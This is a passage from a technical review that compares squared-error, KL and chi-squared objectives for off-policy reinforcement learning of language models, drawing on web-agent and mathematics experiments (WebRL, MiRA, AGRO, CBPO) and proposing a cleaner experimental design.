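so the shift again adds a likelihood term on the stored responses. In Theorem 5 this term fades as the dataset grows, whereas here it keeps its strength, so the policy stays conservative however much data there is.

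With τ = 1, the formula for ρ is the one used in chi-squared preference optimisation, which Audrey Huang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025 in *Correcting the mythos of KL-regularization*. Their method replaces log ρ in DPO with log ρ + ρ, which amounts to penalising the χ² divergence from the reference as well as the KL divergence. The change has little effect near the reference but a large one far from it. To reach π* in the example, c needs a ratio of 35.5, where log ρ is 3.6 and the added term is 35.5. With both penalties applied together, the best policy gives c a probability of 0.037. This protects against a reward model that overrates a response it has rarely seen, but it also limits the probability of a response that deserves its high reward. Sakhi and colleagues cite a proof that this target is minimax for learning from fixed preference data, which means roughly that no method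 has a better worst case.

They tested their advantage against OAPL's by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with groups of four. With data 32 updates old, OAPL became unstable at small β. Its outputs became far less varied and its accuracy fell. The shifted mean remained stable at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. It also reached higher accuracy than OAPL with data 128 and 256 updates old. However, OAPL used the same β for advantages and penalty in this comparison, so the experiment supports the analysis of τ but does not show that the new advantage beats OAPL with the settings its developers use.

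### Filtering the replay buffer

In practice, web-agent developers also restrict the data. WebRL stores only successes, so it doesn't have to estimate the value of intermediate pages in old failures, where a correct click may precede a later mistake. Before each phase, Qi and colleagues also filter the stored actions by their perplexity under the previous phase's model. An action's perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so a perplexity of 1/0.5 means that the model gave the tokens an average probability of one half.

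WebRL keeps actions with an average token probability between 0.5 and 0.95, and MiRA keeps those between 0.5 and 0.9. Both papers report the success rate after training on each band separately:

| Stored actions used for training | WebRL | MiRA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (above 0.95 in WebRL, above 0.9 in MiRA) | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Intermediate | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| Unfamiliar (below 0.5) | 23.0% | 23.6% |
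| All, without a filter | 29.1% | 29.1% |

The order is the same in both systems, but the evidence for WebRL's filter is weak. The test set has 165 tasks, so the gain from 29.1% to 31.5% amounts to four tasks, and these figures come from the first training phase only. The standard error of a success rate near 30% is about 3.6 percentage points. MiRA's gain of 7.3 points is more convincing. The disadvantage of unfamiliar actions appears in both systems and is larger than WebRL's gain from filtering, though the bands may also differ in how much data they contain. Two of the four figures are identical in the two papers despite the different methods and cut-offs, but this may be a coincidence with so few tasks.

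Some restriction on the data seems to remain under a squared error. Unfamiliar successes do not appear to be the most useful ones, even though the model has the most to learn from them. Qi and colleagues suggest that these successes shift the policy too abruptly and harm generalisation, while Wang and colleagues suspect that they destabilise the critic. Both explanations are plausible, and the success rates do not distinguish between them. When the model is far below its target on an action, the coefficient is large, and since the model's parameters are shared, the update also changes its behaviour on pages outside the batch. The critic has probably seen few similar pages, so the target may also be wrong.

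The loss may cause a different problem for familiar actions. If the reference policy gives a one-token action a probability of 0.95, the probability can rise only to 1, so β times the log-ratio cannot exceed 0.051β. An exact advantage stays within this limit, but the critic's estimate for a stored success can be well above it. The loss then keeps pushing the probability toward 1, though β times the log-ratio can never reach the target. This may contribute to the harm that Qi and colleagues observed from repeated training on actions the model already knew.

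The perplexity filter also brings back part of the restriction that the squared error was supposed to remove. In WebRL, the model that computes the perplexity is also the reference policy, π_ref. Qi and colleagues objected to the forward KL partly because a model trained with it forgets successes that π_ref seldom reproduces. Yet their filter discards stored actions to which π_ref gives an average token probability below 0.5, including actions that use the skills the model is closest to losing. A discarded action can return in a later phase only if the model has meanwhile become more likely to take it for some other reason.

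## What do experiments comparing the objectives show?

If every action comes from π_ref, the weighted likelihood derived from the forward KL has the same optimum as the squared log-ratio loss. The two should differ on old data, where weighted likelihood without importance weights leads to a different policy. Testing this requires changing only the loss, but most published comparisons also change the data.

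### WebRL changed the loss and the data together

Qi and colleagues tested their agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on five websites: a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a map. They started from a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, which completed 20.6% of the tasks. Training ran for eight phases. In each, GPT-4o wrote new tasks modelled on ones the agent had failed, and the agent attempted 500 of them. It then trained on these attempts and on up to twice as much data from the replay buffer.

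To support their choice of loss, Qi and colleagues plot success rates over the eight phases for runs trained with the squared error and with the forward KL. The squared-error run does better, but it also had the replay buffer, while the forward KL run trained only on data sampled from π_ref.

A separate ablation gives an idea of how much the buffer matters. In WebRL, the model from the previous phase generates the new attempts and serves as the reference policy, so training on new attempts alone uses the same kind of data as the forward KL run. The table gives success rates after eight phases. I matched the ablation's final values to its runs using the paper's description of the curves, which leaves one value uncertain by two points.

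| Loss | New attempts only | New attempts and replay buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Forward KL | plotted without a final value | no run |
| Policy gradient without a KL penalty | 20.0% | 33–35% |

Removing the buffer lowers the squared-error result by 17.6 points, so the buffer alone could explain a gap of that size between the two plotted curves. A fair comparison for the forward KL run would be the squared-error run that also had no buffer, which ended at 24.8%. A forward KL run with the buffer is missing, and it would show how much harm the mismatch does in practice.

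The policy gradient in the bottom row was trained on the same kinds of data as the squared error. It multiplies ∇log π_θ by the estimated advantage, with no penalty or importance weights. The squared error scores about 5 points higher without the buffer and 8 to 10 points higher with the buffer. This is good evidence that restraining the model helps when some of the data are old. It does not show that a squared error restrains the model better than a KL penalty would, because no run used a KL penalty with the buffer.

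### The main WebRL results

The most widely quoted comparison is between complete methods, all starting from the same fine-tuned model:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 20.6% | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 28.5% | 27.9% |
| DigiRL | 30.3% | 31.5% |
| WebRL | 42.4% | 43.0% |

WebRL scored 14 points higher than advantage-weighted regression on Llama, but the squared error may not account for the whole gap. Qi and colleagues trained advantage-weighted regression offline, using only the attempts from WebRL's first phase, whereas WebRL had eight phases of data and a curriculum that adapted to its failures.

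A closer comparison uses WebRL's results after one phase, which were 31.5% with its filter and 29.1% without it in the perplexity experiment. Advantage-weighted regression reached 28.5%, so WebRL was ahead by five tasks with the filter and one task without it. These runs may still differ in how much replayed data they used, but they suggest that most of the 14 points came from the later phases.

DigiRL is a better baseline because, like WebRL, it ran for eight rounds of interaction and training. It combines an advantage-weighted likelihood loss with a replay buffer, but keeps its tasks fixed. Without its curriculum, WebRL also trains on a fixed set of tasks, and its success rate falls to 33–35%, slightly above DigiRL's 30.3%. Adding the curriculum to DigiRL improves it considerably, though it still does worse than WebRL. The remaining difference may come from the loss, but DigiRL also has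 an extra value function for instructions and selects data differently.

The advantage of the complete WebRL system seems robust. Qi and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds, and WebRL outperformed every baseline. Three prompts for generating tasks gave final success rates of 40.6%, 42.4% and 43.6%.

Qi and colleagues also found that adding old failures to the buffer made progress slower and less steady, even though the loss can lower the probability of bad actions. They attribute this to correct clicks in failed attempts receiving negative advantages. Learning from negative examples thus depends on knowing which actions in a failed attempt were wrong.

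### MiRA's direct replacement of the loss

Wang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the loss. They trained Gemma3-12B on the same benchmark for six phases, starting from a fine-tuned model that scored about 31%. They then removed or replaced one part of their method at a time. Each result below is an average over three runs, and the approximate values come from their learning curves.

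| Version of MiRA | Success rate after six phases |
|---|---|
| Full method with squared error | 43.0% |
| Advantage from the next page's value only | about 37% |
| No reward for progress on subgoals | about 35% |
| KL minimisation instead of squared error | about 33% |

Replacing the squared error with "direct KL minimization" lowers performance by about 10 points, or 16 tasks, the largest drop from any of these changes. It leaves the agent only slightly better than before reinforcement learning. However, the description of the variant gives no further detail, so the result has more than one possible explanation.

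The appendix derives the forward KL objective with actions sampled from π_ref, and notes that replayed data would require samples from the target policy or suitable importance weights. If the variant kept MiRA's usual mixture of new and replayed attempts without such weights, its objective would have the same form as advantage-weighted regression, and the experiment would measure the harm from ignoring the mismatch. If the variant used only data from π_ref, it had less data than the full method, as in WebRL. If it used importance weights, their variance could have caused the poor result.

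Errors in the advantage estimates may also have contributed. MiRA estimates advantages with two learned critics, and the forward KL puts these estimates inside an exponential. At β = 0.1, overestimating an advantage by 0.2 makes the action's weight 7.4 times too large. In the squared error, the same mistake adds 0.2 to the coefficient of the update. If training converged under both losses, the mistake would distort their targets equally. But MiRA makes only one pass over the data in each phase, so the size of an update matters. The forward KL could therefore do worse even on data from the right distribution.

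Wang and colleagues also ran DigiRL and WebRL on the same Gemma model. DigiRL reached 33.3% and WebRL 35.1%, a difference of three tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 30.3% and 38.8%. WebRL, the squared-error system, therefore led by 1.8 points with Gemma and 8.5 with Llama, but neither comparison controlled for the other differences between the two systems.

The same model's score can vary by a few points between evaluations. WebRL's published Llama model scored 42.4% in the original paper but 37.6%, 38.8% and 40.0% in three evaluations by Wang and colleagues. Rerunning the automatic judge on the same attempts changed the success rate by another one or two points. Small differences between results from different papers are therefore not informative, even on the same 165 tasks.

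### Mathematics with new, old and mixed responses

Experiments on mathematics problems avoid some of these difficulties because a program can check each answer and there are no intermediate pages to evaluate. Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with four responses per prompt. They tested AGRO, which minimises the variance of the regularised reward, in three settings.

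With fresh responses and β = 0.001, the off-policy version of AGRO and the KL-regularised policy gradient both raised test accuracy by about 4 points. The similar gains match the theory, because the two methods have the same average gradient on the model's own samples.

A separate on-policy version of AGRO gained about 7 points. This version also accounts for how changing the model changes which responses it samples, which adds a second term to the gradient. The added term may have helped for a reason unrelated to reaching π*. At such a small β, the regularised reward is nearly equal to the reward, at least early in training. If one of four responses is correct, its reward is furthest from the others, and the added term lowers its probability most. If three are correct, the term lowers the probability of the wrong one most. The model therefore becomes more consistent, which helps on problems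 it usually solves and hurts on those it usually fails. The gain is also uncertain because each method was run with two seeds.

In the second setting, AGRO and the KL-regularised policy gradient used the same fixed set of responses from π_ref, with β = 0.01. AGRO reached a higher peak accuracy and also did better after the same number of passes over the data. This supports the theory, but the policy gradient had no importance weights, so the experiment compares AGRO with a method already known to have the wrong optimum on stored data.

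The penalties may also have differed in strength, even at the same β, because AGRO squares the log-ratio of the whole response, while the baseline adds up separate KL penalties for each token. Since the policy gradient without any penalty collapsed on this data, a stronger penalty could explain part of AGRO's advantage.

In the third setting, Tang and colleagues replaced fresh responses with earlier ones from a buffer half the time. They found no significant difference between AGRO and the regularised policy gradient, although the choice of loss had mattered with a completely fixed dataset. Training progressed more slowly per update than with fully fresh data, but the model reached about the same reward for a given KL divergence from π_ref. Tang and colleagues warn that AGRO can still become unstable in extreme off-policy training, and suggest combining it with importance sampling.

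### One regression target for demonstrations and rollouts

In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a squared log-ratio loss on a much wider mixture of data. Their method, CBPO, draws 24 responses per prompt from π_ref to estimate the normalising constant, then uses that fixed estimate for every response, whatever its source.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on 16,254 mathematics problems, each with two correct demonstrations and one incorrect one from a 32-billion-parameter model. The main baseline first imitates the correct demonstrations and then trains with DAPO, a relative of GRPO that also clips probability ratios. They added the extra data to CBPO in stages, so the effect of the loss can be separated from that of the data. The table gives results for the smaller model on four benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each problem.

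| Training | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then DAPO | 42.24% | 64.02% |
| CBPO with the same correct demonstrations and new responses | 42.37% | 63.34% |
| Also incorrect demonstrations | 42.70% | 64.74% |
| Also responses from π_ref | 43.08% | 66.39% |
| Also all earlier responses from training | 44.57% | 68.46% |

The two approaches perform almost equally well when given the same demonstrations and the same budget for new responses. Nearly all of CBPO's final 2.33-point gain in accuracy appears as it receives more data, including 1.49 points when the earlier responses are added. This suggests that the squared error helps by making more data usable, rather than by learning better from the same data.

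Comparisons using only new responses are consistent with this. CBPO reached 41.84% on the smaller model, against 41.37% for DAPO, the best baseline. On the larger model it reached 68.45%, against 67.67% for PPO. When both methods could use old responses, CBPO also nearly tied with trajectory Bellman residual minimisation, scoring 42.69% against 42.31% on the smaller model and 69.27% against 69.23% on the larger one. This is unsurprising, since that method is closely related to the squared log-ratio loss.

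Differences of a few tenths of a point are best treated as ties because the reported variation between runs is implausibly low. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, one of the benchmarks, each method made 960 attempts per training seed. The standard deviations of 0.05 or 0.06 percentage points mean that the five seeds differed by about one correct answer. Random sampling alone would normally change the count by several answers, so the uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

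### How stale were the responses?

CBPO makes ten updates between rounds of generating responses. With 1,280 updates in total, the oldest responses from training are well over 1,000 updates old by the end. Cheng and colleagues varied how many rounds the buffer kept:

| Rounds kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.07% |
| 4 | 43.30% |
| 16 | 43.60% |
| All | 44.56% |

Keeping all the old responses gave the best result, so they evidently did no harm here. But keeping a longer history also changes the mix of responses in the buffer. The buffer always contains 27 demonstrations and reference responses per problem, and the basic method samples uniformly from it. Responses from training make up less than 1% of the buffer when one round is kept, about 7% with 16 rounds, and about 37% by the end with the full history. The improvement may therefore come partly from training more often on responses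 from copies of the model that had already improved on π_ref. An experiment that kept the share of training responses constant would separate this effect from the effect of history length.

It is also unclear whether the squared error was necessary for this benefit, since DAPO never trained on the long history and might also have gained from it with clipped or capped importance weights. Fawkes and Hartford tested this more directly by running GRPO and PPO on the same 50-step-old responses, and both struggled. Sakhi and colleagues used data up to 256 updates old but compared only squared-error methods. Together, these results are good evidence that squared-error methods tolerate stale data, but weaker evidence that they beat well-tuned clipped methods.

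CBPO's accuracy also depended on the quality of its estimate of the normalising constant. When the estimate used 8 reference responses per prompt, accuracy was 42.36%, about the same as imitation followed by DAPO. It rose to 44.15% with 16 responses, 44.56% with 24 and 45.27% with 32. All four cases used the same training data, so the experiment isolates the effect of the estimate well. The 2.9-point range is larger than CBPO's whole advantage over the baseline, so a poor estimate can cancel the benefit of the extra data.

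Two further experiments qualify the results from web agents. Among responses more than 16 rounds old, CBPO did better when it favoured those with a large remaining error and worse when it favoured those with a small one. In WebRL and MiRA, unfamiliar actions were the least useful. The results probably differ because a program checks the mathematical answers in CBPO's experiments, so a large error usually means the model has something to learn, whereas for a web agent it may mean the critic is wrong.

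Making one of the three demonstrations for each problem incorrect also raised accuracy, from 43.46% to 44.56%, but accuracy fell to 42.50% when all three were incorrect. The credit-assignment problem that made old failures harmful in WebRL does not arise here, because each demonstration is a complete answer with a known reward.

### The case for fresh data

Fresh data may produce a better model even if a squared error has the right optimum on stored data. Tang and colleagues summarise three 2024 studies (Xu et al., Tang et al. and Tajwar et al.) as showing that offline training uses far fewer resources than online training but generally improves a model less. Most of that work concerned learning from preferences, and the methods often differed in both loss and data.

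CBPO was tested on both fixed and fresh data with the same loss. On Qwen3-1.7B, training on a fixed set of demonstrations and reference responses gave 38.30%, while training only on the latest responses gave 41.84%. On Qwen3-8B, the figures were 62.74% and 68.45%. Fresh responses added 3.5 and 5.7 points, considerably more than replacing DAPO or PPO with CBPO on fresh data. The fixed dataset had the advantage of demonstrations from a much larger model, but it did not include the current model's new mistakes. Generating responses during training also takes more compute, so the comparison is not at equal compute.

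Several recent web agents rely on fresh interaction. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) train an agent end to end on its own attempts, rewarding it only for completing the task. They argue that on-policy updates are often more stable and avoid the need to maintain a buffer and filter out old attempts. They also stress that an agent's early decisions determine which situations it meets later. An old trajectory follows from another agent's decisions, so it may contain pages the current agent rarely reaches. Wang and colleagues cite *WebAgent-R1* as evidence that on-policy training can surpass imitation.

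*OpenWebRL* (2026) uses a similar approach on live websites. It trains small screenshot-based models, mainly Qwen3-VL-4B, by repeatedly collecting new attempts and updating the model with group-relative policy optimisation. Bai and colleagues also trained on fresh attempts in *WebGym*, imitating only the successful ones. These systems show that a web agent can learn without a replay buffer or a squared error, but not how well the same system would have done with older data.

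*OpenWebRL* also uses some off-policy data. It first fine-tunes its model on a small set of attempts by a stronger open model, because small general-purpose models often lack the knowledge to operate websites. Wei and colleagues also found that initial imitation was important. Stored demonstrations can help the agent succeed for the first time, after which its own attempts become more informative.

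In the WebRL ablation, performance without the buffer deteriorated over the phases, which seems to contradict the case for fresh data. This is plausibly because WebRL writes new tasks for every phase and replaces the reference policy. Without the buffer, nothing in the later training data represents the earlier tasks, and the penalty only keeps the model near its most recent version. In CBPO's experiments, the same problems return several times and π_ref stays fixed, so the model has less to forget. Old data may matter most when the tasks keep changing.

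### What a clean test would hold fixed

A controlled comparison of the losses would start with fixed datasets, so that every method trains on the same responses. If each method generated its own data, a small early advantage would lead to better data later, and the final difference would not be due to the loss alone. Mathematics problems would be the best first tasks, because their rewards are reliable and one can estimate the soft value in advance from many reference responses.

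A fair comparison would use the same model, starting point, π_ref and β for all methods. Changing π_ref or β would change π*, giving the methods different targets. The best learning rate depends on the size of a loss's gradients, so it should be tuned separately for each method with the same budget. All methods should also use the same reward and soft-value estimates and the same filter, if there is one.

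Three datasets would be enough for a first test: responses from π_ref, responses from an old checkpoint, and a mixture of several sources with known probabilities. On each dataset, one would train with the squared error, the forward KL without correction, the forward KL with importance weights, and an importance-weighted policy gradient for the reverse KL. Capping the weights changes the target of the forward KL, so it could be a separate condition.

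The theory predicts that, in this design, the squared error and the uncorrected forward KL should perform similarly on plentiful data from π_ref and differently on the other two datasets. If the squared error were better by the same margin on all three, its advantage would have to come from something else, such as less noisy updates. If importance-weighted training matched the squared error on old data, the mismatch would be real, but importance weighting could correct it in data that old.

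The experiments above mostly report success or accuracy, so they show which method made a more capable model but not which came closer to π*. In the three-response example, success rate would rank the policy from uncorrected training on the replay buffer (98.8%) above π* (35.5%). A clean test should also report the regularised reward, which is the average reward minus β times the average log-ratio, estimated on fresh responses from the final model.

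In a second stage, each method could generate new responses, replacing the data every 1, 10 or 100 updates. The number of generated responses, the number of updates and the proportion of demonstrations should stay the same. This would measure how stale data affects the whole training system, including how each loss changes the data later used for training.

For web agents, the test would also need more than 165 attempts per method. At success rates near 40%, the difference between two runs of that size has a standard error of about 5 points if the attempts are independent. Reliably detecting a true difference of 5 points would take about 1,500 attempts per method. These could include repeated attempts at the same tasks, but they would have to come from several separately trained models, because repeatedly evaluating one model doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.
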